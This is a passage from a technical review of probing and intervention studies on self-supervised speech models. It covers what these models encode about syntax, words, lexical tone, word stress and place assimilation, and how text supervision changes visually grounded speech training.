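*The man who saw the dog ran* and *the man saw the dog who ran* contain the same words, but the clause beginning with *who* describes the man in the first and the dog in the second. Any method that has only the bag of words, without their order, must predict the same syntax tree for both.

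Such pairs are presumably rare in audiobooks and captions, and in ordinary sentences much of the structure can be inferred from the words. *Because* and *which* usually introduce another clause, which adds levels to the tree. Articles come with nouns, and prepositions come with phrases of their own. The number of words is also informative, and it can be computed from a bag of words by adding up the counts.

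The middle layers of the speech models predicted tree depth better than the bag of words once the researchers added the word count to the layers' vectors. The addition is reasonable, since averaging over time removes the most direct trace of length, but it also shows that the margin was small enough to depend on such details. Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the syntactic information in these models is entangled with information about words, and that little of it is abstract structure. A model could get most of the score by encoding which words occur in a sentence and hardly anything about how they fit together.

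However, two representations can get equal scores without containing the same information. A speech model might fail to encode many words but score just as well because it encodes some real structure. Separating the two requires including words and syntax in the same analysis. *Beyond Decodability* did this three years later with an encoding probe, and Shen and colleagues take the separate contribution of syntax as evidence of structure beyond the lexicon.

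That conclusion depends on what counts as syntax, because the syntactic features also included each word's position in the sentence and the total number of words. A linear classifier could predict a word's part of speech from its fastText vector with 62.8% accuracy and its grammatical relation with 41.7%. The same vectors explained only about 1% of the variance in word position, sentence length or total tree depth. Some of what the syntactic features added may therefore be information about position and length, which is hardly evidence of grammar. Removing these two features separately would show whether this is the case.

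### Speech models compared with BERT

An earlier study, *What all do audio transformer models hear?* (2021), by Shah and Chen with Yaman Kumar Singla and Rajiv Ratn Shah, had reached a much stronger conclusion about speech models. It was published in 2022 with Singla as first author. The study tested wav2vec 2.0 and Mockingjay, another self-supervised speech transformer, on 46 features, from pitch and pauses to the number of nouns. Tree depth was the only syntactic feature. The probe was a small three-layer neural network, and the table shows how far its error in predicting tree depth from each speech model was below or above its error from BERT, using each model's best layer.

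| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Mockingjay |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | −57% | −74% |
| Wikipedia sentences in synthetic speech | −35% | −48% |
| Non-native speakers reading aloud | +59% | +80% |

On LibriSpeech, two speech models that had never received text seemed to encode sentence structure far better than BERT. Shah and Chen suggest that this was because both speech models had been trained on LibriSpeech, whereas BERT had been trained on Wikipedia. Their figures only partly support this explanation. If it were right, BERT should have done better than the speech models on the Wikipedia sentences, but for tree depth it did so only when they compared final layers, and by less than 8%.

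Shen and colleagues call the earlier study's results surprising and even implausible. They also used LibriSpeech recordings on which wav2vec 2.0 had been trained, and BERT still did better, so training on these recordings can't fully explain the earlier results. They suspect that the earlier study scored its probes on the same data used to train them. The 2021 version of that study, however, lists separate parts of LibriSpeech for training and testing.

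Sentence length may be a better explanation. Shah and Chen did not control for word count, and Mockingjay's first layers predicted tree depth better than its later layers did, though one would expect early layers to encode simple properties like duration more than grammar. The reversal for non-native speakers also shows how much the result depends on the recordings. The 2023 findings are more convincing because two different methods gave similar results and the researchers checked for length, but neither study establishes exactly why their results differ.

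### French and Dutch

Both English studies averaged over whole utterances. In *What has LeBenchmark Learnt about French Syntax?* (2024), Dugonjić, Pupier and colleagues instead tested individual words, mostly from spontaneous conversation. They studied a large wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 7,000 hours of French. They located each word using time stamps from forced alignment, averaged its frames, and trained a linear classifier on each of the 24 layers.

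One classifier predicted which of 20 parts of speech a word was. The other predicted how many places away the word's head was, meaning the word it depends on grammatically. In "Alors donc c'est pour euh" ("So so it is for uh"), the head of *alors* is *est*, three words later, so the correct answer is +3.

| Task | Best layer | Accuracy | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 15 | 65.5% | 24% |
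| Position of the head | 14 | 52% | 35% |

Accuracy again peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones, where the classifier for heads did no better than with an untrained model. The study includes the untrained baseline that *Wave to Syntax* lacked, and it shows the same pattern across layers in another language and in unscripted speech. The classifier for heads was most accurate when the head was next to the word or when the word had no head.

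Dugonjić and colleagues did not control for word identity, so both tasks are open to the same doubt as the English ones. A French article usually stands just before its noun, so a classifier that recognises *le* can output +1 without analysing the sentence.

In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models on 831 hours of Dutch. They tested for syntax with a structural probe, a method from text research that looks for a linear transformation of the word vectors that puts words close together when they are close in the sentence's syntax tree. The score is the percentage of the tree's links that the probe gets right. Because neighbouring words are often linked, a model that encodes only word order could also score fairly well. The researchers therefore compared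 the results with those for artificial trees that link each word only to its neighbours, and they report that the scores reflect at least some syntax.

In wav2vec 2.0 and the first version of HuBERT, information about words and syntax was mostly concentrated in the same layer, the seventh of 12. This could be because the words largely carry the syntax or, as de Heer Kloots and colleagues suggest, because the middle layers are where the model combines sound over longer stretches.

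They also cite results that make speech models look stronger than they did in 2023. Orhan and colleagues (2026) recovered dependency trees, which link each word to its head, from a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of speech. The accuracy approached that of text models. He and colleagues (2025) found that self-supervised speech models sometimes matched or beat ASR models in tests of whether sentences are grammatical.

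### Whether the models represent words at all

The bag-of-words argument assumes that speech models encode words. The word-presence tests of 2017 and later word probes had not ruled out the simpler possibility that the models encode only phonemes. The phonemes /k æ t/ identify the word *cat* almost uniquely, so a probe may recognise words from phonemes alone. Choi and colleagues had also compared the vector similarity of synonyms with that of near-homophones, and their results suggested that such models encode little beyond sound.

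In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) object that a similarity calculated over all dimensions can hide information held in a few of them. They instead removed phoneme information from the vectors and checked whether a linear probe could still identify the word. They tested the base versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 frame by frame on LibriSpeech recordings containing 8,217 different words.

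To remove phoneme information, they fitted a ridge regression that predicts a frame's vector from its phoneme label, then subtracted the prediction. This is roughly the same as subtracting that phoneme's average vector. If a frame of the /k/ in *cat* has the vector (0.9, 0.3) and the average for /k/ is (0.4, −0.2), subtracting leaves (0.5, 0.5). They repeated this with pairs of neighbouring phonemes and with triphones, which are sequences of three.

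At layer 9 of HuBERT, the subtraction reduced the accuracy of a phoneme probe from 86% to 28%. Always choosing the most common phoneme would be right 11.6% of the time, so some phoneme information remained. The method worked less well near the beginning and end of the models, so the conclusions are based on the middle layers. In HuBERT's last convolutional layer, the subtraction made phonemes easier to identify, and in the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0, the probe still identified more than half of them.

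Word accuracy peaked at a little over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Removing single phonemes did not change this pattern, but removing triphones lowered accuracy substantially in most layers. In the best layers, words of three to six phonemes also became harder to identify, but accuracy stayed well above 50.3%, the accuracy of always guessing the most common word for a given triphone. Huo and Dunbar conclude that the models encode words partly independently of the phonemes at that point in the recording and probably treat words as units.

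The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. A frame in the middle of *elephant* could lose the information about its triphone and still reflect the sounds at both ends of the word. A probe could then identify the word from this longer stretch of sound, even if the model had no separate unit for *elephant*. Huo and Dunbar acknowledge this possibility. They stopped at three phonemes because longer sequences occur too rarely for a reliable regression.

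How they divided the data may also matter, but they describe it only as five-fold cross-validation. If they assigned individual frames to folds at random, frames from a single spoken word would end up in both the training and the test data. The probe could then succeed partly by recognising that particular moment in the recording. Keeping all frames of an utterance in the same fold would rule this out.

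Huo and Dunbar also tried the method on word discovery, where a program divides untranscribed speech into words and groups those it identifies as the same. They scored the groups by the edit distance between the phonemes of their members, where lower is better. With settings from earlier work, removing single phonemes from HuBERT's layer 9 improved the score from 0.508 to 0.463, which is a little surprising because groups whose members sound alike score better. Removing triphones worsened the score to 0.556, perhaps because sequences of phonemes help to locate word boundaries. The method needs phoneme labels, which most untranscribed speech lacks, so the improvement is mainly evidence about what the vectors contain.

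Homophones offer one way to test what the models encode about a word besides its identity, because they share all their phonemes. De Heer Kloots and colleagues used the ABX test to check whether two occurrences of a Dutch word have more similar vectors than the word and its homophone. The models trained on Dutch generally did better than a model trained on sounds other than speech. Most of the pairs were singular and plural forms, or present and past forms of a verb, such as *aanbelanden* and *aanbelandden* ("end up" and "ended up"). The test is therefore mostly about grammatical context, and the researchers caution that speakers may pronounce such pairs slightly differently.

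## Controlled tests of tone, stress and sound change

Phoneticians and psycholinguists reduce doubts like the one about the Dutch homophones by building stimuli that differ in one known respect. Researchers at Tilburg, Nijmegen and Amsterdam have used such stimuli to study tone, stress and how sounds change next to other sounds. Ordinary English spelling marks none of these, so analysis methods developed on English text were of little use for studying them.

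### Lexical tone

In Mandarin, *ma* means "mother" with a high level pitch, "hemp" with a rising pitch, "horse" with a dipping pitch and "scold" with a falling one. Linguists number these tones 1 to 4. By one estimate, more than 60% of the world's languages use pitch to distinguish words to some degree. The main cue to a tone is the fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the vocal cords vibrate, but voice quality, such as creakiness, is also a cue.

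In *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of wav2vec 2.0 to test whether models trained only on audio encode tone, and whether the training language has to be tonal for them to encode it.

| Training language | Tonal | Hours of audio |
|---|---|---|
| English | No | 960 |
| French | No | 1,000 |
| Mandarin | Yes | 1,000 |
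| Cantonese | Yes | 2,800 |
| Vietnamese | Yes | 13,000 |

The main test used 30 hours of Mandarin recorded in a laboratory. The researchers averaged each layer's vectors over a syllable and trained a linear classifier to predict which of the four tones it had, using 223,851 syllables for training and 45,772 for testing. No string of phonemes in the test data occurred in the training data. This matters because some syllables, such as *gei*, nearly always have the same tone (the third, for *gei*), so a classifier that recognised the syllable could predict its tone without any information about pitch.

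For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the F0 contour around the middle of the syllable, on MFCCs from the same stretch, and on vectors from a Chinese version of BERT, which takes only written characters as input. Every layer of every speech model beat the two acoustic baselines, and both baselines beat BERT. The English and French models therefore encoded Mandarin tone to a substantial degree, though they had been trained on non-tonal languages. Accuracy was higher overall for the models trained on tonal languages. It rose in their upper layers but dropped sharply in the final layers of the English and French models.

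The acoustic baselines are weak, however. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a neural classifier identified the four tones from MFCCs with an error rate of 15.56% on other recordings, so the sound contains more tone information than a linear classifier can extract. The models' vectors also reflect neighbouring syllables. This probably helps identify the tone, because a pitch that is high for one speaker may be low for another, and those syllables show the speaker's range.

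Differences in training data and architecture complicate the comparison between languages. The Vietnamese model was trained on 13 times as much audio as the Mandarin one, and the Cantonese model had a different architecture with nearly twice as many parameters. The comparison of Mandarin with English and French is cleaner because those three models were trained on about the same amount of read speech.

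Shen and colleagues tested the models on 15 hours of Vietnamese, which they treated as having eight tones. The Cantonese model did slightly better than the English one, mostly in the later layers, and the Mandarin model did about as well as the English one. Training on one tonal language therefore does not always help with another. The researchers think the most likely reason is that Vietnamese tones depend more on voice quality, while Mandarin tones depend mainly on pitch.

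Fine-tuning for ASR improved tone classification in the Mandarin and Vietnamese models but worsened it in the English model. Mandarin transcription requires tone to identify the right character, and Vietnamese spelling marks tone directly, whereas English transcription doesn't require it. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) also examines whether a model benefits from training on the language being tested.

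### Tone in models, children and adult listeners

To compare models with people, Shen and colleagues trained two models from scratch, one on 712 hours of Mandarin and one on 710 hours of English. They trained a classifier on each pair of tones. The Mandarin model's advantage was largest for tones 1 and 4 and for tones 2 and 3, two pairs that non-native listeners tend to confuse.

The labels may explain part of the gap for tones 2 and 3. When one third-tone syllable follows another, speakers pronounce the first with a second tone (tone sandhi), but the labels still mark it as third. The Mandarin model could have learned to recover the original tone from the following syllable, while training on English would not have taught the other model this rule. If so, some of the gap exists because the Mandarin model learned sandhi, not because it encodes pitch better.

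The results for consonants look less like human perception. English speakers tend to hear the Mandarin sounds spelled *ch*, *zh* and *q* as a single English *ch*, and *s*, *z* and *c* as a single *s*. But the English and Mandarin models were about equally accurate on both groups, and differed only on *sh* and *x*. The English-trained model therefore doesn't share English listeners' difficulty in telling *ch*, *zh* and *q* apart, although Shen and colleagues consider the overall pattern similar to human perception. The classifier was also trained on 92,413 labelled Mandarin syllables, which makes it a poor stand-in for someone hearing the language for the first time.

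Young children are more sensitive to tones than to consonants. To see whether the models similarly learned tones before consonants, the researchers tested both models every 5,000 training steps, up to 85,000. Accuracy for both tones and consonants passed the acoustic baselines after about 10,000 steps, with no obvious difference between them, though the first few tests could have missed a brief early difference. The researchers report no comparison with untrained networks, but the rise in accuracy during training suggests that the models learned much of the tone information.

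### Word stress

The English noun *protest* is stressed on the first syllable and the verb on the second. Dutch has similar pairs, such as *canon* (a body of cultural works) and *kanon* (a piece of artillery). Stressed syllables tend to be longer, louder and higher in pitch, and their energy falls off less steeply at high frequencies. But a stressed syllable in fast speech may be shorter than an unstressed one in slow speech, so a listener has to compare each syllable with the speech around it.

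Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (2024), in *The Processing of Stress in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, tested how wav2vec 2.0 represents stress in English words spoken in isolation. Classifiers trained on the output of the convolutional layers did about as well as classifiers trained on acoustic measurements, and the stress information they detected was specific to each vowel. Classifiers trained on the transformer layers did better, but got worse without the surrounding context, as expected if these layers encode stress relative to other syllables. A classifier trained on some vowels also worked to some extent on a vowel it had not been trained on. This is good evidence that the representation is partly abstract, because a classifier that had only learned what each stressed vowel sounds like would fail on a new one.

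The follow-up, *Word stress in self-supervised speech models* (Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz, 2025), moved to whole sentences in five languages. The position of stress varies in Dutch, English and German, while stress generally falls on the first syllable in Hungarian words and the second to last in Polish words. The model was XLS-R, a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on 500,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, including these five. The recordings came from Common Voice, a collection of short sentences that volunteers read aloud.

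The researchers used only two-syllable words and took stress labels from a dictionary or, for Polish and Hungarian, from the rule. They averaged the frames of each vowel in four of the model's 24 transformer layers and trained small neural classifiers to tell stressed vowels from unstressed ones. They scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

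TP and TN count the stressed and unstressed vowels that the classifier labels correctly. FP counts the unstressed vowels it labels as stressed, and FN counts the stressed vowels it labels as unstressed. Guessing scores about 0 and perfect classification scores 1. If the classifier labels 90 of 100 stressed vowels and 90 of 100 unstressed vowels correctly, it scores (8,100 − 100) / 10,000, or 0.8.

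Stress was easiest to classify at layer 17 in all five languages, and the model's vectors did much better than acoustic measurements. In Polish and Hungarian, the acoustic measurements were poor predictors, but the layer 17 vectors worked about as well as in the other languages. Bentum and colleagues point out that the model might encode where words begin and end, which would be enough to classify stress in a language with fixed stress.

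The same shortcut is available in the other three languages. The last column of the table gives the score of a classifier that labels every first vowel stressed and every second vowel unstressed. These scores are calculated from the percentages that Bentum and colleagues report.

| Language | Words | Stress on first syllable | Score from position alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 158,000 | 75% | 0.50 |
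| English | 523,000 | 82% | 0.64 |
| German | 265,000 | 84% | 0.68 |
| Polish | 321,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Hungarian | 105,000 | 100% | 1.00 |

Much of a high score in English or German may therefore come from position. When the researchers grouped the layer 17 classifiers by their performance on each of the five languages, the first split separated classifiers for fixed-stress languages from those for variable-stress languages. They interpreted this as a difference in how the model represents stress. But position could also explain the split, because Polish and Hungarian classifiers that had learned only to detect first syllables would also have behaved alike.

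Pairs like the two forms of *protest* remove the shortcut, because either syllable can be stressed. *How Does a Deep Neural Network Look at Lexical Stress in English* (2025) used them to examine convolutional networks trained to detect stress. The networks learned from words without such a partner, like *wallet* and *extend*, and reached up to 92% accuracy on held-out data. For the pairs, a relevance method attributed the predictions mostly to the spectrum of the stressed vowel, especially its first two formants (the resonances that give a vowel its quality), although the rest of the word also contributed. These networks were trained on stress labels, so the result does not show what XLS-R relies on, but the same pairs would be a good test of that.

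### Place assimilation

In fast speech, *clean pan* often comes out as "clea[m] pan". Speakers make /n/ with the tongue behind the teeth and /p/ with the lips, and when they close their lips early for the /p/, the /n/ becomes [m]. Phonologists call this place assimilation. Listeners compensate for the change, usually without noticing it, and understand *clean*.

There are two main explanations. Listeners may know that *cleam* is not a word and choose the nearest real word, which psycholinguists call lexical compensation. Or they may have learned that /n/ can become [m] before sounds made with the lips, and undo the change only where it could have happened. This is phonological compensation, and it predicts that listeners should recover *clean* more readily from "clea[m] pan" than from "clea[m] spoon", because /n/ does not become [m] before /s/.

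Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, tested the two explanations on a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. They first used recordings from a 2009 experiment by Isabelle Darcy and colleagues. A speaker had deliberately pronounced 16 words in three conditions: with the changed consonant before a word that could cause the change, with the changed consonant before a word that could not, and with the normal consonant as a control. Each word was recorded in three carrier sentences per condition, giving 48 recordings per condition.

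The model wrote the original consonant 40% of the time in contexts that could not cause the change. In the transcriptions listed by Pouw and colleagues, it did so in 36 out of 48 cases (75%) when the context could cause the change. The following sound clearly affects what the model writes, but the 40% suggests that something else does too, probably knowledge of words. For example, the model once transcribed "we[p] pants" as *wept pants*, and it always transcribed "plai[ng]" as *playing*.

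Results varied widely between words. The model transcribed *clean*, *own* and *green* correctly in every recording, whatever followed, but never got *tan*, *plain* or *sad* right when their last consonant had changed. The following sound made a difference for eight of the 16 words, always in the expected direction. How often a word pair occurs in the fine-tuning data explains only part of the variation (a correlation of 0.40). The model always recovered *mad brother*, which never occurs in that data, but in two of three recordings it wrote *greak match* for *great match*, which occurs 43 times.

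In the second experiment, the changed form was itself a word. "A quick ru[m] picks you up" could contain either *rum* or *run*, while "a quick ru[m] does you good" can only contain *rum*. The model compensated much less often than in the first experiment, and only slightly more often where the following sound allowed it. Neither lexical nor phonological compensation alone explains both experiments, since purely lexical compensation would ignore the following sound and purely phonological compensation should treat *cleam* and *rum* alike.

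The third experiment added a preceding sentence that favoured the hidden word, such as one about starting the day with a burst of activity. The added sentence had no effect. The average probability of the original consonant was 0.14 with it and 0.17 without it, and an unrelated sentence made no difference to the transcriptions either. In an initial test, Whisper compensated more often overall, but the preceding sentence did not influence it.

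### Where the model compensates

The transcriptions show when the model compensates, but not where in the network. Pouw and colleagues therefore trained probes on recordings of ordinary American English to distinguish /n/ from /m/, and similar pairs. They applied the probes at each layer to the frame where the model had output the consonant in question.

For a normal [n], the probes predicted /n/ at every layer. For an [m] that the model also transcribed as *m*, they predicted /m/ at every layer. When the model compensated, they predicted /m/ in the early and middle layers and /n/ in the later ones. This places the compensation in the later layers, after the model has encoded the consonant as spoken. The last layer is the least informative, because the output layer computes the letter directly from it, so a probe there is almost bound to match the transcription. In the model before fine-tuning,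 the probes gave similar results except in the final layers. Part of the shift may therefore come from learning to predict hidden audio, without any text.

Pouw and colleagues used interventions to find which parts of the recording cause the shift, which a probe can't show. They looked for pairs such as "thi[m] packet", which the model transcribed as *thin packet*, and "thi[m] leaflet", transcribed as *thim leaflet*. They ran the model on the second phrase, replaced the output of a single component with its output from the first phrase, and checked whether *thim* became *thin*. The components were the 12 attention heads in each layer, which move information between frames, and the small network at the end of each layer, which processes each frame separately.

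Replacing the output of that small network in one of the first five layers changed *thim* to *thin*, provided that the replacement covered the seven frames around the [l] of *leaflet*. Replacing a single frame was not enough, and replacing the whole word had no stronger effect. From layer 6 onwards, the replacement worked only within the word *thim*. By then, information about the following consonant had apparently reached the frames of the [m]. Two attention heads, in layers 4 and 5, seem to have carried it there, since changing the information they took from the [l] also changed the transcription.

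Unlike the probes, the interventions show that one neighbouring sound can determine whether the model compensates, but they do not show that word knowledge is unimportant. The researchers chose pairs in which the model compensated in only one of the two contexts, which excluded phrases like "clea[m] spoon", where word knowledge would matter most. Both phrases also contained the same "thi[m]", so swapping activations between them could not reveal what the model's knowledge of *thin* contributed. The small networks behaved the same way in several other pairs, but the important attention heads varied, so there may be no single circuit for assimilation.

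### Phonological features as directions

Place assimilation changes one feature of a consonant and leaves the others alone. /n/ and /m/ are both nasal and both voiced (the vocal cords vibrate), and differ in where the speaker blocks the air. Work by researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon suggests that self-supervised models encode such features separately. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, tested whether features add and subtract like numbers:

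r[b] ≈ r[d] − r[t] + r[p]

Here r is the vector a model produces for a sound. [d] and [t] differ only in voicing, so subtracting the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] should leave a voicing vector. Adding that to the vector for [p] should give the vector for [b]. Suppose one dimension encoded voicing and another the place where the air is blocked. If [t] is at (0.1, 0.2), [d] at (0.9, 0.2) and [p] at (0.1, 0.8), the voicing vector is (0.8, 0), and adding it to [p] gives (0.9, 0.8). This result is voiced like [d] and made with the lips like [p], as [b] is.

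The researchers formed 236 sets of four sounds from English recordings and 468 from recordings of 95 other languages, covering 19 features. A set counted as a success if the calculated vector was more similar to the target sound than a random different sound was, but less similar to it than another instance of the target was. The table gives each model's best reported layer.

| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
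|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

All three models were trained only on English, and 68% of the sets from other languages contained a sound that English lacks. WavLM, a model similar to HuBERT, did as well on these sets as on the English ones. The test is fairly lenient because the result only has to beat the average wrong sound, not the nearest one.

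A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers averaged WavLM's vectors for all voiced consonants, subtracted the average for all unvoiced ones, and added multiples of the difference to the frames of a sound. A separately trained network then turned the vectors back into audio. For all eight features tested, the acoustic measurements changed gradually in the direction that phonetics predicts. For example, adding more of the voicing vector to a [b] made the voicing start steadily earlier, whereas human listeners divide the same continuum sharply into /b/ and /p/. The network that produces the audio may account for some of this behaviour, and the researchers used only one type.

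### Neighbouring sounds in separate subspaces

Because of context mixing, a frame also reflects the sounds around it. If the model used one voicing direction for all of them, it could not encode which sound was voiced. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, propose that it uses a different set of directions for each position. They calculated a voicing vector for the previous sound from the middle frame of the current one:

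v₋₁ = (mean vector after a voiced sound) − (mean vector after an unvoiced sound)

They did the same for the current sound and for sounds up to two places away. Vectors for different positions were close to orthogonal, so changing one hardly affects the others. This is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space of about a thousand dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. The relations between features also recurred at every position, which is stronger evidence. For instance, the vectors for "high" and "low" vowels pointed in opposite directions whether the vowel was the current sound or a neighbour. The vectors were longest for the current sound and shorter for more distant ones.

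The timing of the switch between positions also matched the speech. In WavLM, near the border between two sounds, evidence for a feature of the "next" sound fell as evidence for the same feature of the "current" sound rose, and the two curves crossed where human annotators had marked the border.

These findings help explain several of the earlier probing results. A linear probe can use one direction and discard the rest, so it can identify a phoneme even when the frame also encodes its neighbours. Those neighbours do affect methods based on overall distance, such as ABX and basic RSA, which would partly explain why these methods sometimes miss what a probe finds. The findings also strengthen the main objection to Huo and Dunbar's claim that models treat words as units, because the models encode sounds two places away, and subtracting a triphone does not remove that information.

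These findings may help explain how a model handles assimilation. A frame of the [m] in "clea[m] pan" would have the [p] in its "next sound" directions, and the model needs that information. But Choi and colleagues studied large models without fine-tuning, and wav2vec 2.0, the type that Pouw's group used, gave the weakest results of the three. They also did not test whether a model uses these directions.

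The 19 features do not include tone or stress, so it is unknown whether either has its own direction. Nobody has run these tests on the image-trained recurrent networks, where random weights alone produced good phoneme scores.

### Resemblance to human listeners

The wav2vec 2.0 recogniser and the listeners in the original experiments both compensated for assimilation more when the following sound allowed it. This rules out the explanation that the model only picks the nearest word, but it is much weaker evidence that the model and the listeners work in the same way.

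Very different systems can show the same pattern of compensation for assimilation. Pouw and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bing'er and colleagues of traditional speech recognisers, which combine statistics about sounds with statistics about sound sequences. The versions that best predicted human compensation had no dictionary, no knowledge of word boundaries, and none of a transformer's layers or attention heads. Assimilation is regular in English speech, so any system that learns the regularity will produce human-like results on this test.

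The stimuli can also make a model's errors resemble a human listener's. The second and third Mandarin tones both end with a rise when spoken in isolation, and a classifier may confuse them for that reason alone, whether or not it works like a human listener.

The listeners and the model also did different tasks. Darcy's 26 participants heard a word in isolation and pressed a button to say whether it occurred in a sentence, while the model transcribed the sentence. The model compensated more often overall, but the listeners had just heard the normal pronunciation and may have been unusually alert to the change. In the *rum* and *run* experiment, 83 British listeners saw a word on a screen right after hearing "ru[m]" and decided whether it was a real word. A faster response to *run* counted as compensation. With a helpful preceding sentence, listeners responded about 20 milliseconds faster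 where the following sound allowed the change, and no faster where it did not. Response times can reveal that a listener briefly considered *run*, but a transcription can't show this for the model, so Pouw and colleagues also checked the model's probabilities.

Because the probabilities did not change either, the preceding sentence's lack of effect probably reflects a real difference between this model and people. Pouw and colleagues attribute it to the training, which rewards predictions about single frames and seldom requires information from an earlier sentence. Such differences may be more informative about mechanism than similarities, since they point to information that the model doesn't use, but they need careful interpretation. XLS-R, for example, showed no sign of the "stress deafness" of Hungarian listeners, who are relatively insensitive to differences in stress. But it had learned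 from 128 languages, and it may have succeeded by detecting word boundaries.

Pouw and colleagues suggest making the tasks more alike by training a probe to detect whether *clean* occurs in "clea[m] pan". Such a probe would also work on models that have never received text, whose situation is closer to a child's. The researchers also propose testing whether people, like the model, need only a single following sound to compensate. In Dutch, *tuinbank* ("garden bench") can become "tui[m]bank", and recordings of brain activity suggest that listeners react to the [m] differently depending on the sound after it. If a single sound is enough, listeners should compensate after hearing only "tui[m]b".

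## Experiments that change or follow the training

Probing a fully trained network can reveal a property, but not which part of the training produced it. To investigate this, researchers can train versions of a network that differ in one respect, or run the same analysis on copies saved during training.

### Adding written captions to image training

A network trained with images may learn that speech is a sequence of symbols, but nothing predisposes it to. In *Symbolic inductive bias for visually grounded learning of spoken language*, Chrupała (2018) suggests that people learn more efficiently partly because they evolved to expect this structure. To give a network a similar bias, he added a second training task, matching spoken sentences with their spelling.

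The speech encoder had a convolutional layer and four recurrent layers. Both tasks used the lower two recurrent layers, and only the image task used the upper two. Training alternated between the tasks one batch at a time and used the same kind of margin loss for both. On validation captions from Flickr, the right photograph ranked in the top ten 21.8% of the time without the text task and 27.9% with it. Adding a third task, matching written captions with photographs, raised this only slightly, to 28.1%.

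To test whether the text task helps only by giving the network more speech, Chrupała trained one version in which the text task used the same 34 hours of Flickr captions as the image task, and another in which it used about 1,000 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks. They scored 27.9% and 28.0%, so he attributes the improvement to the bias towards symbols and not to the extra data. The comparison supports him, although the differences between audiobooks and captions may have offset some of the benefit of more speech.

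The table shows how the three-task version differed from a network trained only with images.

| Measure | Images only | Images and text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in identifying the speaker | 29.7% | 8.5% |
| Accuracy in decoding phonemes | 52.8% | 57.8% |
| Correlation with spelling (RSA) | 0.194 | 0.212 |
| Correlation with photographs (RSA) | 0.187 | 0.222 |

The clearest change is the loss of information about the speaker. A sentence has the same spelling whoever reads it aloud, so the text task encourages the network to discard the voice. The gain in phoneme decoding is smaller, but Chrupała also tested a network with random weights, which reached 48.6%. Training with images alone raised this by only 4.2 percentage points, and the text tasks added another 5.0. He calculated the correlations only for the best run of each version, so the small difference for spelling may not be reliable.

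The text task helped most when it did not share the upper layers with the main task. When both tasks shared all four recurrent layers, the top-ten score was 25.5% with the Flickr captions and 22.3% with LibriSpeech, hardly better than without text. This agrees with the earlier layer-by-layer results, in which form was more prominent in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones. It is also stronger evidence than a probe score, because forcing the top layer to encode spelling made the network worse at its main task than when the two tasks shared only lower layers.

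### Transcribing the speech first

Chrupała's network couldn't produce transcripts, so he couldn't compare it with the traditional approach, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the caption and a second network matches the text with photographs. Higy, Elliott and Chrupała (2020) made this comparison on the Flickr recordings in *Textual Supervision for Visually Grounded Spoken Language Understanding*. They trained two such pipelines, an independent one whose second network learned from correct written captions and a sequential one whose second network learned from the recogniser's output, including its errors. They also trained two networks that took speech directly and had a secondary text task, either transcription or Chrupała's matching task.

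Translations may be easier to collect than transcripts for some languages. Hokkien, spoken by many millions of people in Taiwan and southeast China, has no standardised writing system, but bilingual speakers could translate recordings into Mandarin. The researchers simulated this situation by replacing the English transcripts with Japanese translations, which were available for about two-fifths of the captions. For a fair comparison, they also trained the networks on the English transcripts of that smaller set. The table gives the share of validation captions for which the right photograph ranked in the top ten.

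| Network | English, full set | English, smaller set | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 41.6% | 28.0% | 28.5% |
| Speech with matching task | 45.1% | 35.6% | 33.7% |
| Speech with transcription or translation task | 56.9% | 47.8% | 39.4% |
| Independent pipeline | 64.2% | 58.6% | 34.7% |
| Sequential pipeline | 64.2% | 59.8% | 34.5% |
| Correct text instead of speech | 70.2% | 65.3% | 62.6% |

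With English transcripts, both pipelines clearly did best. A transcript must therefore leave out very little of what identifies the photograph. But people had read these captions aloud from a screen, and Higy and colleagues expect natural conversation to favour networks that take speech directly, since intonation carries more information there.

When the text was Japanese translations, the network trained with translation as a secondary task did best. Translation is harder than transcription, and a pipeline passes every mistake on to the network that chooses the photograph. A secondary task only shapes the layers it shares with the image task, so its mistakes affect the choice of photograph less.

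Higy and colleagues also reduced the number of transcripts while keeping all the speech and images. The sequential pipeline performed best as long as at least 3.8 hours of speech had transcripts, because its recogniser could transcribe the remaining captions and provide training text for the second network. Below that point its score fell abruptly, and at 1.3 hours the network with a transcription task overtook it. By then, however, the network with a transcription task was hardly better than the one trained without text. For Japanese, 4.5 hours of translated speech was too little to help any of the networks.

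Images can still help when transcripts are available, at least for a different task, finding recordings related in meaning to a written keyword. In *On the Contributions of Visual and Textual Supervision* (2019), Ankita Pasad and colleagues report that training with images as well as text consistently improved retrieval across varying amounts of transcribed speech, up to 34 hours. They had only a small set of keywords and human judgements, and they leave open whether the benefit extends to speech that doesn't describe a visual scene.

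### Speech to children and speech to adults

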